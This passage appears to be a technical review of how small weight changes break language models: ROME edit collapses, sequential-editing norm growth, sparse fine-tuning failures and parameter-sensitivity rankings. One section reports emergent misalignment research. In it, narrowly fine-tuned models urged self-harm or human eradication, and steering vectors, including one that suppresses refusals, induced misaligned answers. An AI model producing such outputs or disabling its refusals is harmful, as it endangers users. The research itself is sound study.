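Fewer than 0.4% of the edits caused a collapse in any model, so an average over all edits would hardly show the problem. Every edit to Llama-2-7B, harmful or not, changed the same matrix of about 45 million weights, under 1% of the model. Yang and colleagues compared the worst edit with a harmless one and found that the worst edit had changed the weights much more.

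Locality, the usual check for side effects, measures whether an edit leaves the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, and it missed some of these collapses. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the manufacturer of an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score but raised perplexity to 6,275. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, got a locality score of zero, but perplexity stayed at 68.4.

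In most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits on this pattern. Of these, 469 (about a third) made GPT-2 XL collapse, nearly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. Every edit altered the same number of weights, so the form of the subject predicted the damage far better than that number did.

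### Why the update explodes

Two groups traced the collapses to a difference between ROME's published formula and its code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code uses two different keys. One is the averaged key k, and the other, written k₀ here, comes from the prompt with nothing in front of it. The code changes W by

(t − W k₀) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)·k₀)

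In the published formula, the denominator is a weighted squared length of k, so it is always positive. The code's denominator is a product of two different vectors, which can be close to zero even if both vectors are long.

Suppose the bare key in the invented example is (1, −0.01). The denominator is then 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 instead of 26. An ordinary token with x = (10, 1) now gets 120 times the change meant for the subject, and one with x = (10, −1) gets −80 times that change. The bare key still gets exactly 1 times the change, so the edited block produces the intended output for the original prompt but ruins its output for other prompts. This helps explain why single edits scored so well in tests. On 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.9% with the faulty code.

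*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured the two parts of the update separately. It compared the collapsing edits with 1,000 normal ones and averaged the results.

| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapsing edits | Norm of numerator, normal edits | Norm of numerator, collapsing edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 79.9 | 168.6 |
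| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 88.7 | 140.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 4.6 |

The numerators differ by a factor of four at most, while the denominators differ by factors of 240 to 320.

The denominator is tiny when the bare key is unlike the averaged one, which happens when the subject is the first token. A first token can attend only to itself, which also gives it unusual activations in Llama models. In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, the keys of different first tokens are on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Almost any word therefore has nearly the same key when it comes first, and that key is very different from the word's key in the middle of a text. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the subjects of the harmful edits, the subjects' keys became normal. The edits that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse did not do the same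 to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, because these models begin every text with a special token, so the subject never comes first. They also collapsed when that token was removed.

The 21 harmful edits to Llama-2-7B have subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and Yang and colleagues did not explain them. Massive activations may be responsible, since Llama-2-7B also produces one at the first full stop in a text. In the bare prompt, the first full stop is the one in the subject. The random prefixes can contain an earlier full stop, and the massive activation would then occur there instead, giving the subject a very different key. Nobody seems to have tested this.

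Using the averaged key throughout the update prevented the collapses. In a rerun of the harmful edits, the worst perplexity for GPT-2 XL was 26,085 with the original code and 70.7 with the corrected code, compared with 68.8 before editing. For Llama-2-7B, the correction reduced it from 10,575 to 33.2, the same as the unedited model's. But the corrected edits mostly failed to install the new fact in these cases, with success rates of 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B. The corrected code installs the fact for a subject that follows other text, but the test prompts begin with the subject. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

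Gupta and colleagues found that using the bare key throughout also prevented the sudden collapses, so the fault lies in mixing the two keys. They then made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, after which 62% of the edits still held with the original code, 98% with the averaged key and 99.9% with the bare key. However, even with the averaged key, the score on neighbouring facts that should not have changed was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. They note that the updates kept growing and that performance on other tasks still declined as edits accumulated.

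### Thousands of edits to the same matrices

Long sequences of edits cause gradual damage because small side effects add up. Suppose each edit adds 1% of its change vector to every ordinary token. After 10,000 edits, the total added to each token is about as long as one full change vector if the vectors point in random directions, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way.

The editing method and the choice of facts both affect how soon a model fails. Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row to Llama-2-7B. With ordinary facts, ROME left perplexity almost unchanged at 37.5, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, raised it to 99.8. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the updates, raised it to 44,600. With facts that had caused collapses in single edits, ROME raised it to 1.2 × 10¹¹. With most combinations of method and model, the model collapsed within 60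 of these edits. GPT-2 XL didn't collapse under MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

Later work has tracked the norms of the edited matrices. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 XL, these norms always rose under four different editing methods, while the other matrices stayed the same. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit edited the down projections of layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. Over up to 10,000 edits, the norms grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit, and no edit lowered them. AlphaEdit limits its updates to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

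A slower rise in the norm doesn't guarantee that the edits still work. *MEMOIR* (2025) tested Llama-3 after 7,000 edits and found that MEMIT's success rate was 0% and AlphaEdit's was 2%. GRACE, which retrieves stored edits as needed, still had a success rate of 100%, but only 31% on rephrased questions. *UniEdit* (2025) describes the same weakness in GRACE and reports that ROME's performance declined the most as the number of edits grew.

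Two papers look for the cause in how successive edits interact. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links the damage to interference with the matrix's dominant singular directions, the few input directions that the matrix amplifies most. Its method, REVIVE, protects these directions, which also slowed the growth of the norm. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares editors that ignore earlier edits with editors that produce the same result as inserting all the facts at once. With the first kind, models lost much of their language understanding within a few hundred edits, and their weights grew without limit. With the second kind, the norms stayed fairly stable and general language understanding survived 10,000 edits. The number of edits is therefore also a poor predictor of the damage.

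### Broad misconduct from one trained direction

A model can also stay fluent while its behaviour gets worse on all kinds of topics. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues describe the first known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When users asked it about other subjects, the model sometimes told them to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

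The standard test samples many answers from the model to each of eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the coherence limit keeps garbled text from counting as misaligned.

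In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Their dataset had 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. On a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank-one adapter trains 10,240 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. LoRA multiplies the product of the two trained vectors by a fixed scale, which was 256 here, so small trained numbers can produce a large update. The share of misaligned answers to the eight questions rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began. The model's compliance with harmful requests, tested separately, did not change strongly.

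Training more parameters can make the broad effect weaker. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used insecure code to train adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on Qwen2.5 models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Models with higher-rank adapters learned the narrow task better, since they answered with code more often and the code was more often insecure. Training all the weights produced no broad misalignment. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the rate was about 2% or less at every rank. Rao and colleagues saw a clear effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, so the training data probably matter too.

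Even one trained vector can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky left the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct unchanged. He trained a vector of 5,120 numbers to make the model write harmful code in one example, then added the vector to the model's activations while it answered the eight questions. He made four such vectors, each for a different kind of harmful code. Because they often made the model refuse to answer, he added a second vector that suppresses refusals.

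When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words containing "surveil" in 2, 27, 18 and 10 of the first 100 answers with the four harmful-code vectors. It never did so when unmodified or with only the refusal-suppressing vector. On a question about gender roles, however, the refusal-suppressing vector alone also changed the answers. With it, 26 answers contained "nurturing", compared with none from the unmodified model and between 2 and 33 with the harmful-code vectors. The vectors also made more answers incoherent.

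Dunefsky suggests that a single vector has too little capacity to learn a narrow solution and so is more likely to find a general one. The results at different ranks fit this idea. But the four vectors differed, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.37, so more than one direction seems to cause misalignment.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) show in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that an adapter can act like a constant vector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option, using a rank-64 adapter on the down projection of one layer. They recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used essentially one direction despite its higher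 rank. A vector trained directly for the same task generalized at least as well as the adapter, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where neither did well. These experiments didn't involve harmful behaviour.

However, an adapter can do more than add a vector. *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that LoRA on a single layer caused emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but vectors extracted from the adapter only partly reproduced it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors built from a narrow task produced harmful answers that were more coherent than those of fine-tuned models, though the severity varied considerably between models.

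### How much of the effect is real

Measured misalignment rates are often low enough that the choice of control matters. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, describes fine-tuning on data expressing unusual tastes instead of harmful advice. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) did after training on scatological preferences. A misalignment rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data were responsible.

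A closer control is to train on the same prompts with good answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, on eight open models. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out any on the subject of the training data. The control models showed almost no increase in misconduct, so training on a subject isn't enough to cause it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, with rank-32 adapters, so their results don't show how much the effect varies between training runs or whether a rank-one adapter would produce the same pattern.

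Rao and colleagues found that superficial features of the data can also mislead. They trained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, and after only 40 examples its misaligned answers had mostly disappeared. Further training on risky advice didn't bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they used answers of similar length, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is more fragile than earlier work implied. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the adapter's direction turns sharply when misalignment begins.

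### Damage that perplexity misses

Perplexity easily detects a collapse after a bad ROME edit, but it can miss emergent misalignment almost entirely. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate at which a model begins its answer to a question with a harmful proposal from 0.1% to 15%. If the choice depends on one token and the rest of the answer is equally predictable either way, the KL divergence at that token is 0.16 nats. Averaged over a 200-token answer, this is less than 0.001 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.08%. Real fine-tuning changes other things too, but a model whose answers are coherent must still predict ordinary language fairly well.

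The misalignment test has the opposite weakness. It discards incoherent answers, so a model that produces gibberish after a bad edit would show almost no misaligned answers.

The same vector can cause both kinds of harm at different strengths. When Dunefsky increased the strength of one vector, the share of misaligned answers to the question about ruling the world rose while coherence fell. At still higher strengths, the model mostly wrote code or talked about hacking instead of answering the question. This result comes from one vector and one question, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of rank-one updates. A moderate addition at every token can change what a model writes while leaving it fluent. A much larger addition, like those ROME produces when its denominator is tiny, overwhelms the information the model needs to write coherently.

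## Fine-tuning only a few chosen weights

Sparse fine-tuning trains a small set of individual weights and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a rank-one adapter trains a few thousand numbers but alters every weight in a matrix. Some models depend heavily on a few weights. Subramanian and colleagues tried to adapt OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B to a new task by training only those weights, and both models' performance fell to chance.

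### Training the largest weights

They trained each model on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions and tested it on 2,376 others. Training went through the questions three times in batches of 16, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. In each run, they trained only a chosen set of weights and froze the rest of the model. For comparison, they also trained randomly chosen weights in the down projections, and rank-8 LoRA adapters.

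| What they trained | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest weights | 1,000 | about 25% | 26.1% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest weights | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Largest 100 and their neighbours | about 900 | 24.96% | 26.3% |
| Largest 1,000 and their neighbours | about 9,000 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
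| Largest 4,096 and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Training 100 weights did as much damage as training 8,192. For OLMo-7B, it did more damage than zeroing the model's two super weights, which left accuracy at 60.5%.

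The runs with neighbours also trained the eight entries around each large weight in the matrix, to test whether the large weights need to adjust together with them. In the largest of these runs on OLMo-1B, the loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, far above the roughly 10.8 that would result from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

Being adjacent in a weight matrix means little, though. Reordering a feed-forward block's intermediate numbers, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, changes which weights are side by side but not the output. Of the eight entries around a weight, two multiply the same intermediate number, two write to the same output coordinate, and the other four are effectively arbitrary.

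The results were similar on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question. OLMo-1B scored 61.6% before training, 53.2% after training its 100 largest weights, and 50.7%, close to chance, after training 1,000. LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 2 scored 59.6% and 58.6%, so no method improved on the original model. The paper lists 4,096 trained numbers for the rank-1 adapter, but that covers only one matrix. If the adapters covered all 64 attention matrices, as in the other runs, the total was 262,144.

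### How firm the comparisons are

Subramanian and colleagues tested the randomly chosen weights with only one random seed. The gap between 26% and 64% is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table are much less certain. In ten runs with different seeds, LoRA on OLMo-1B's attention matrices averaged 62.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. The table's 66.88% is almost nine standard deviations higher, so something besides the seed probably differed. The randomly chosen weights scored above the ten-run average, so there is no good evidence that LoRA on the attention matrices works better than training randomly chosen weights. On OLMo-7B, the ten LoRA runs averaged 66.05%, which is worse than no fine-tuning.

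As with the zeroing experiment, the paper is inconsistent about whether the weights were chosen by magnitude or from activation spikes. It calls all of them super weights, but Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model and only two in OLMo-1B, so nearly all the weights in a set of 100 must have been chosen by magnitude.

The random weights were all in down projections, but only 52 of the 100 largest weights in the whole model are. If the trained set came from this whole-model ranking, almost half of it was in other matrices, which affects the comparison with the random weights.

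In another experiment, they froze the parts of the attention adapters whose row and column numbers matched the positions of large weights in the down projections. This froze 6.8% of the adapter parameters in OLMo-1B. Average accuracy was the same to two decimal places with and without the restriction, and eight of the ten runs gave identical answers. On OLMo-7B, all ten runs did. Runs that train different parameters would normally disagree on at least a few of the 2,376 questions, so the restriction may not have taken effect. Even if it did, the frozen parameters and the large weights are in different matrices and share only row and column numbers, so the result is weak evidence about super weights.

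### How far Adam moves a weight

Adam and AdamW keep a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. At each update, they move the weight by

step = learning rate × m / √v

If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, then m and √v are both 0.001 and the step equals the learning rate. The step is the same if the gradient is always 1,000. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, shows that the step doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients and is at most roughly the learning rate. The step is smaller if the gradient keeps changing sign, because m is then close to zero.

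Training on 2,251 questions in batches of 16 for three passes takes about 422 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight that moves in the same direction at every step drifts by about 0.042, which is about 20% of the mean size of the large weights in OLMo-1B (0.206). If each step went up or down at random, the drift would be about 0.002, or 1%.

Subramanian and colleagues measured an average change of 8.19%, and more than a third of the weights changed by over 10%. The weights must therefore have moved fairly consistently in one direction. The largest change was 30.89%, about what a weight of size 0.14 would show if it moved the same way at almost every step. The researchers contrast the 8.19% with an average change of 0.15% under LoRA, but the LoRA figure is for the same row and column numbers in the attention matrices. Those LoRA runs didn't change the down projections at all.

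Adam's steps are a problem if some weights affect the output much more than others. The gradient of a down-projection weight is the error signal at the coordinate it writes to, multiplied by the intermediate number it reads. If one weight reads an intermediate number 50 times larger than another weight in the same row does, its gradient is 50 times larger, and the same change to each weight affects the block's output 50 times more for the first. The table compares the two weights under three update rules.

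| Update rule | Relative size of the step | Relative change in the block's output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 50 | 2,500 |
| Adam | 1 | 50 |
| Gradient divided by curvature | 1/50 | 1 |

Under the formula for small updates, the diagonal term for a weight grows with the square of the activation it multiplies. If one weight's activation is 50 times larger than another's, equal steps from Adam would therefore differ 2,500-fold in their effect on the KL divergence. A ratio of 50 is realistic for some layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Subramanian and colleagues found that outlier activations around the feed-forward blocks were 5 to 10 times the average in most layers, but 41 to 52 times the average in three of them.

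### Explanations for the collapse

Subramanian and colleagues give several explanations. One is that fine-tuning needs to move a model in certain directions that involve many weights at once, which a small set of individual weights can hardly do. By their calculation, 8,192 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights cover about 0.0006% of what is needed. But this is equally true of randomly chosen weights, and fine-tuning those improved the model. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the argument predicts only a weak result, not a collapse.

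They also blame a lack of coordination, because each trained weight changes while the rest of its row and column stays frozen. Again, the same is true of the random weights.

They propose that the collapse comes from a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which leads to a large gradient and a large update, which makes the activation larger still. They don't prove this, and it doesn't fit the optimizer they used, Adam, because a larger gradient doesn't make Adam take a larger step.

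In an appendix, Subramanian and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that optimizers protect these weights by moving them less. Their derivation assumes that each step is the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the last row of the table above. But they acknowledge that Adam's steps are about the same size everywhere, and they found that the weights moved by 8% on average. If the optimizer had held these weights nearly still, OLMo-1B would have stayed near 60.65%.

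Their measurements of curvature don't support the argument well either. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they estimated the curvature of the loss at large weights and at random weights in the same matrix. In theory, it should have been about 100 times higher at the large weights. The average ratio was 2.48 and the median was 0.86, so a typical large weight was no more sensitive than a random one. A few were much more sensitive, with ratios of up to 74.5. This agrees with the zeroing experiments, in which a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance.

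Adam's step size suggests another explanation. To a first approximation, the first step of training lowers the loss by

learning rate × (|g(1)| + |g(2)| + … + |g(k)|)

where g(1) to g(k) are the gradients of the trained weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4,096 random weights each have a gradient of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step should lower the loss by about 0.0004 nats, and 422 such steps by about 0.17, a reasonable amount for fine-tuning. If the gradients are 50 times larger, the formula gives 0.02 nats per step and 8.6 in total. That is more than three times OLMo-1B's entire loss on Wikipedia text, about 2.6 nats, so training would have to overshoot. Adam doesn't take smaller steps when this happens, unless the gradients start to change sign.

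This would explain why the random weights improved the model at the same learning rate that ruined it with the large ones. But this explanation assumes that the large weights in OLMo-1B have much larger gradients, which the paper doesn't report. Changes to the super weights alone are unlikely to be the cause, since Yu and colleagues could usually double a super weight without lowering accuracy. More likely, many weights changed the output in the same direction, or a few other sensitive weights were among the 100 largest. Repeating the runs with a learning rate 100 times lower would help show whether the choice of weights or the size of the steps caused the collapse.

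### Random weights and biases

The best learning rate depends on which weights are trained. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports training random subsets of the weights in several models. For OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, training 0.001% of the weights came within two percentage points of training 0.1%. The smaller subsets needed much larger learning rates and ended up further from their starting values. The loss had lower curvature for smaller subsets, which may be why they tolerated larger steps.

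*BitFit* (2021) proposed training only the bias terms, and reported good results on all the GLUE tasks it tested. A table in the survey *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) gives RoBERTa-base an average score of 85.2 with only its biases trained, about 0.1 million parameters, and 86.4 with all weights trained. (The survey lists the full model as 5 million parameters, but RoBERTa-base has about 125 million.) On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, training only the biases scored 84.0 and full training 91.9, but on RTE, a small inference test, training only the biases scored higher, 81.5 to 78.7.

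Zeroing 48 gains and biases was enough to ruin RoBERTa's predictions, so BERT-style models depend heavily on some of their biases. Fine-tuning the biases still improves these models. Critical parameters can therefore be safe to train, at least when they are trained together with the other biases and at a suitable learning rate.

It is less clear whether biases are special. According to *Unfreeze with Care* (2022), the BitFit experiments found that tuning a random subset of parameters didn't work as well as tuning the biases. The random-masking results seem to contradict this. The learning rate may explain the difference, since a random subset can look useless if the steps are too small.

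### One added vector per layer

Many recent models have no biases to train, but they are easy to add. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector to the residual stream after every layer and froze all the original weights. Llama-3.1-8B then has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 0.002% of the model. They used reinforcement learning, which has the model write several solutions to each problem and makes the correct ones more likely. The table shows the accuracy after training and testing on GSM8K.

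| Model | Before training | All weights | Added vectors | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

The added vectors recovered most of the gain in every model. Some of that gain probably does not come from better mathematics, because an answer counted only if the model put it inside a box marker. A model that scores 0.6% may be solving some problems correctly but not using the required format. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models already had the necessary skills and that the vectors brought them into use.

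The learning rates were also much higher for the vectors than for full training, by factors ranging from 5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 1,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained a single vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the model's average score on six mathematics tests. Before this training, the model scored 14.3% when it sampled tokens at random from its probabilities and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, training vectors at all layers raised the score to 42.9%, and full training raised it to 43.8%. A vector at a single middle layer raised it to about 40%.

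The vector after the last layer is the easiest to interpret because it acts almost directly on the logits. It reached 29.4%, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, gave about three quarters of that gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opening word that became more likely was "Step", and the effect was weaker. A small change at the first token can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

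The position of the vector also mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only about 21% with a vector after layer 23 or 24, compared with 35.5% after layer 22 and 38.2% after layer 25. The researchers traced the low scores to the normalization at the start of layer 25.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts in order of strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest parts of each matrix, with their output directions in U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V. The update is

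W′ = W + U Σ (v(1) P(1) + v(2) P(2) + …) Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v(1), v(2) and so on. If TinyLoRA kept only the strongest part of the weight matrix, with strength σ, and trained one number v, then P would be a single number p and the update would only scale that part, changing its strength from σ to σ(1 + vp). With two parts, the update also mixes their directions.

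Many matrices can share trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has seven matrices in each of its 28 layers, so training one number per matrix takes 196 numbers, and sharing reduces this to 13. Training those 13 numbers still changes nearly every entry of the matrices, which hold most of the model's 7.6 billion parameters.

Morris and colleagues report raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, and to 95% by training 120. The 76% baseline is doubtful, because their main results table gives 88.2% for this model before training and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. The untrained scores in that table come from another paper, which may have tested the models differently. If 88.2% is the right baseline, the gain is only a few points, rather than 15 or more.

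Harder tests give clearer evidence. After training on a more difficult set of problems, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when only 13 numbers were trained, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all weights. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all weights, and training 196 produced 87%.

The method worked less well when Morris and colleagues trained on written solutions instead of rewards. The model scored 83% on GSM8K with 13 trainable parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that written solutions contain many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that a model with few trainable parameters can't separate these from the useful ones. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempted solution, and the model made four attempts per problem, so the useful signal is small enough for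 a few parameters to store.

Like Sinii and colleagues, they suspect that the model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five.

### What the successful methods share

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the success of LoRA and TinyLoRA to updates that cover a whole layer. Such updates may well help. LoRA on the down projections gave their best result on OLMo-1B, even though it also changed the super weights. But training the 4,096 random weights worked without covering a layer, and the added vectors worked without changing any weights.

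In the successful cases, each training step probably changed the model's outputs only moderately. An added vector shifts every token by the same amount. A TinyLoRA number rescales or mixes the strongest parts of a matrix, so a small change to the number alters those parts only slightly. The choice of learning rate also helps keep the steps moderate. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.0002, for each number of trained parameters and kept the best. The runs that ruined OLMo all used the same learning rate.

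Moderate steps don't guarantee a good result, since a rank-one adapter can make a model behave badly while leaving it fluent. A small change that helps one model can also harm a closely related one. When Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, that version got 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance by about a third as much as its own vectors raised it.

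## Finding sensitive parameters and protecting them

A small update is easier to make safely if one knows which weights the model depends on. Testing every weight is impractical, so researchers rank the weights with a score that takes little compute and test only the highest-ranked ones.

### What each ranking measures

| Ranking | What it computes | Cost | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The size of each weight | No model runs | Ignores the activation that the weight multiplies |
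| Activation spikes | The largest numbers entering and leaving each down projection | One run per text | Finds only down-projection weights with an extreme input and an extreme output |
| Gradient | How fast the prediction error changes as each weight moves | A forward and a backward run per text, and one stored number per weight | Is close to zero where the model is flat, even if a larger change would ruin it |
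| Noise sensitivity | How far each activation moves when the embeddings are noisy | 100 runs on one short text, then one run for each set of masked activations | Ranks activations, each of which can depend on thousands of weights |

A weight's magnitude and gradient also depend on how the model divides a product between two matrices. Multiplying a row of the up projection by 10 and dividing the matching column of the down projection by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but it makes the row's weights ten times larger and their gradients ten times smaller. The row therefore moves up a ranking by magnitude and down a ranking by gradient. Subramanian and colleagues relied on magnitude to choose which weights to zero in five models, and it failed on all five.

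The search for activation spikes is more reliable if it uses many texts. In the test of OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, the nine positions that spiked every time stood well apart from the next most frequent one, which spiked in only 63.3% of the passages. From the counts for all the positions found, a single passage would flag the nine and, on average, between 4 and 15 others. The list stopped changing after about 100 passages, so a reliable version of the search takes only minutes on one graphics processor. (The paper's introduction mentions 20 texts, but its methods and results give 1,000.)

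A weight can spike in every text without being important. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers, while both of its published super weights are in layer 1. Candidates from a single prompt are even less reliable, and most of those that Wesel found in mixture-of-experts models could be removed without harm.

Qin and colleagues used their noise ranking to find critical activations in every model they tried, but protecting individual weights would also require finding which weights behind each activation matter.

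### Multiplying the weight by its gradient

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, combine the magnitude and gradient rankings. Their score, WAG, is

WAG(i) = − θ(i) × g(i)

where θ(i) is weight i and g(i) is the derivative of the prediction error with respect to it. In an invented example, weight A is 2 with a gradient of −0.001, B is 0.01 with a gradient of −0.1, and C is 0.5 with a gradient of −0.05. Magnitude ranks A first and the gradient ranks B first. The scores are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.025, so WAG ranks C first. Pruning methods have long used this product to estimate the cost of removing a weight. Datta and colleagues study it as a measure of importance in its own right.

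The score measures sensitivity to relative changes. If each weight changes by a small fraction ε(i), so that 0.01 means a 1% increase, the error changes by about

− [ε(1) WAG(1) + ε(2) WAG(2) + …]

Rescaling the up and down projections doesn't affect the score, because a weight's gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. Datta and colleagues also prove that, among small relative changes of a given total size, the most harmful one shrinks weights with positive scores and enlarges weights with negative scores, each in proportion to its score.

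They tested the score on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, using two sets of coding problems (HumanEval and HumanEval+), the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the commonsense test HellaSwag. They ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices together and set up to two weights per million to zero, starting from the highest scores, the lowest (most negative), or the largest regardless of sign. For comparison, they repeated this using the weights themselves and the gradients in place of the score.

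Removing weights chosen by any of the three versions of WAG ruined the models after far fewer removals than choosing them by magnitude or gradient alone. Removing about 1,500 of Llama-3.2-3B's weights this way, or 0.5 per million, brought its score near zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number by magnitude or gradient didn't consistently cause collapse.

Setting a weight to zero is a change of −100%, so the formula predicts that the error will rise by the weight's score. Removing weights with high scores should therefore increase the error, and removing weights with negative scores should reduce it. In the tests, removing either group ruined the models. The formula holds only for small changes, and each test removed hundreds or thousands of weights completely. The score seems to identify sensitive weights but not predict the effect of removing them.

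WAG can also miss a weight that matters. In the earlier two-token example, a weight of 9.21 gives the correct token a probability of 0.9999. The gradient is −0.0001 and the score is about 0.0009, but setting the weight to zero raises the error by 0.69 nats, about 750 times what the score predicts. A super weight could score low for the same reason, since moderate increases to super weights hardly changed accuracy. Datta and colleagues didn't compare WAG with activation spikes or noise sensitivity, so it is unknown whether WAG would find the published super weights.

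### Three kinds of failure

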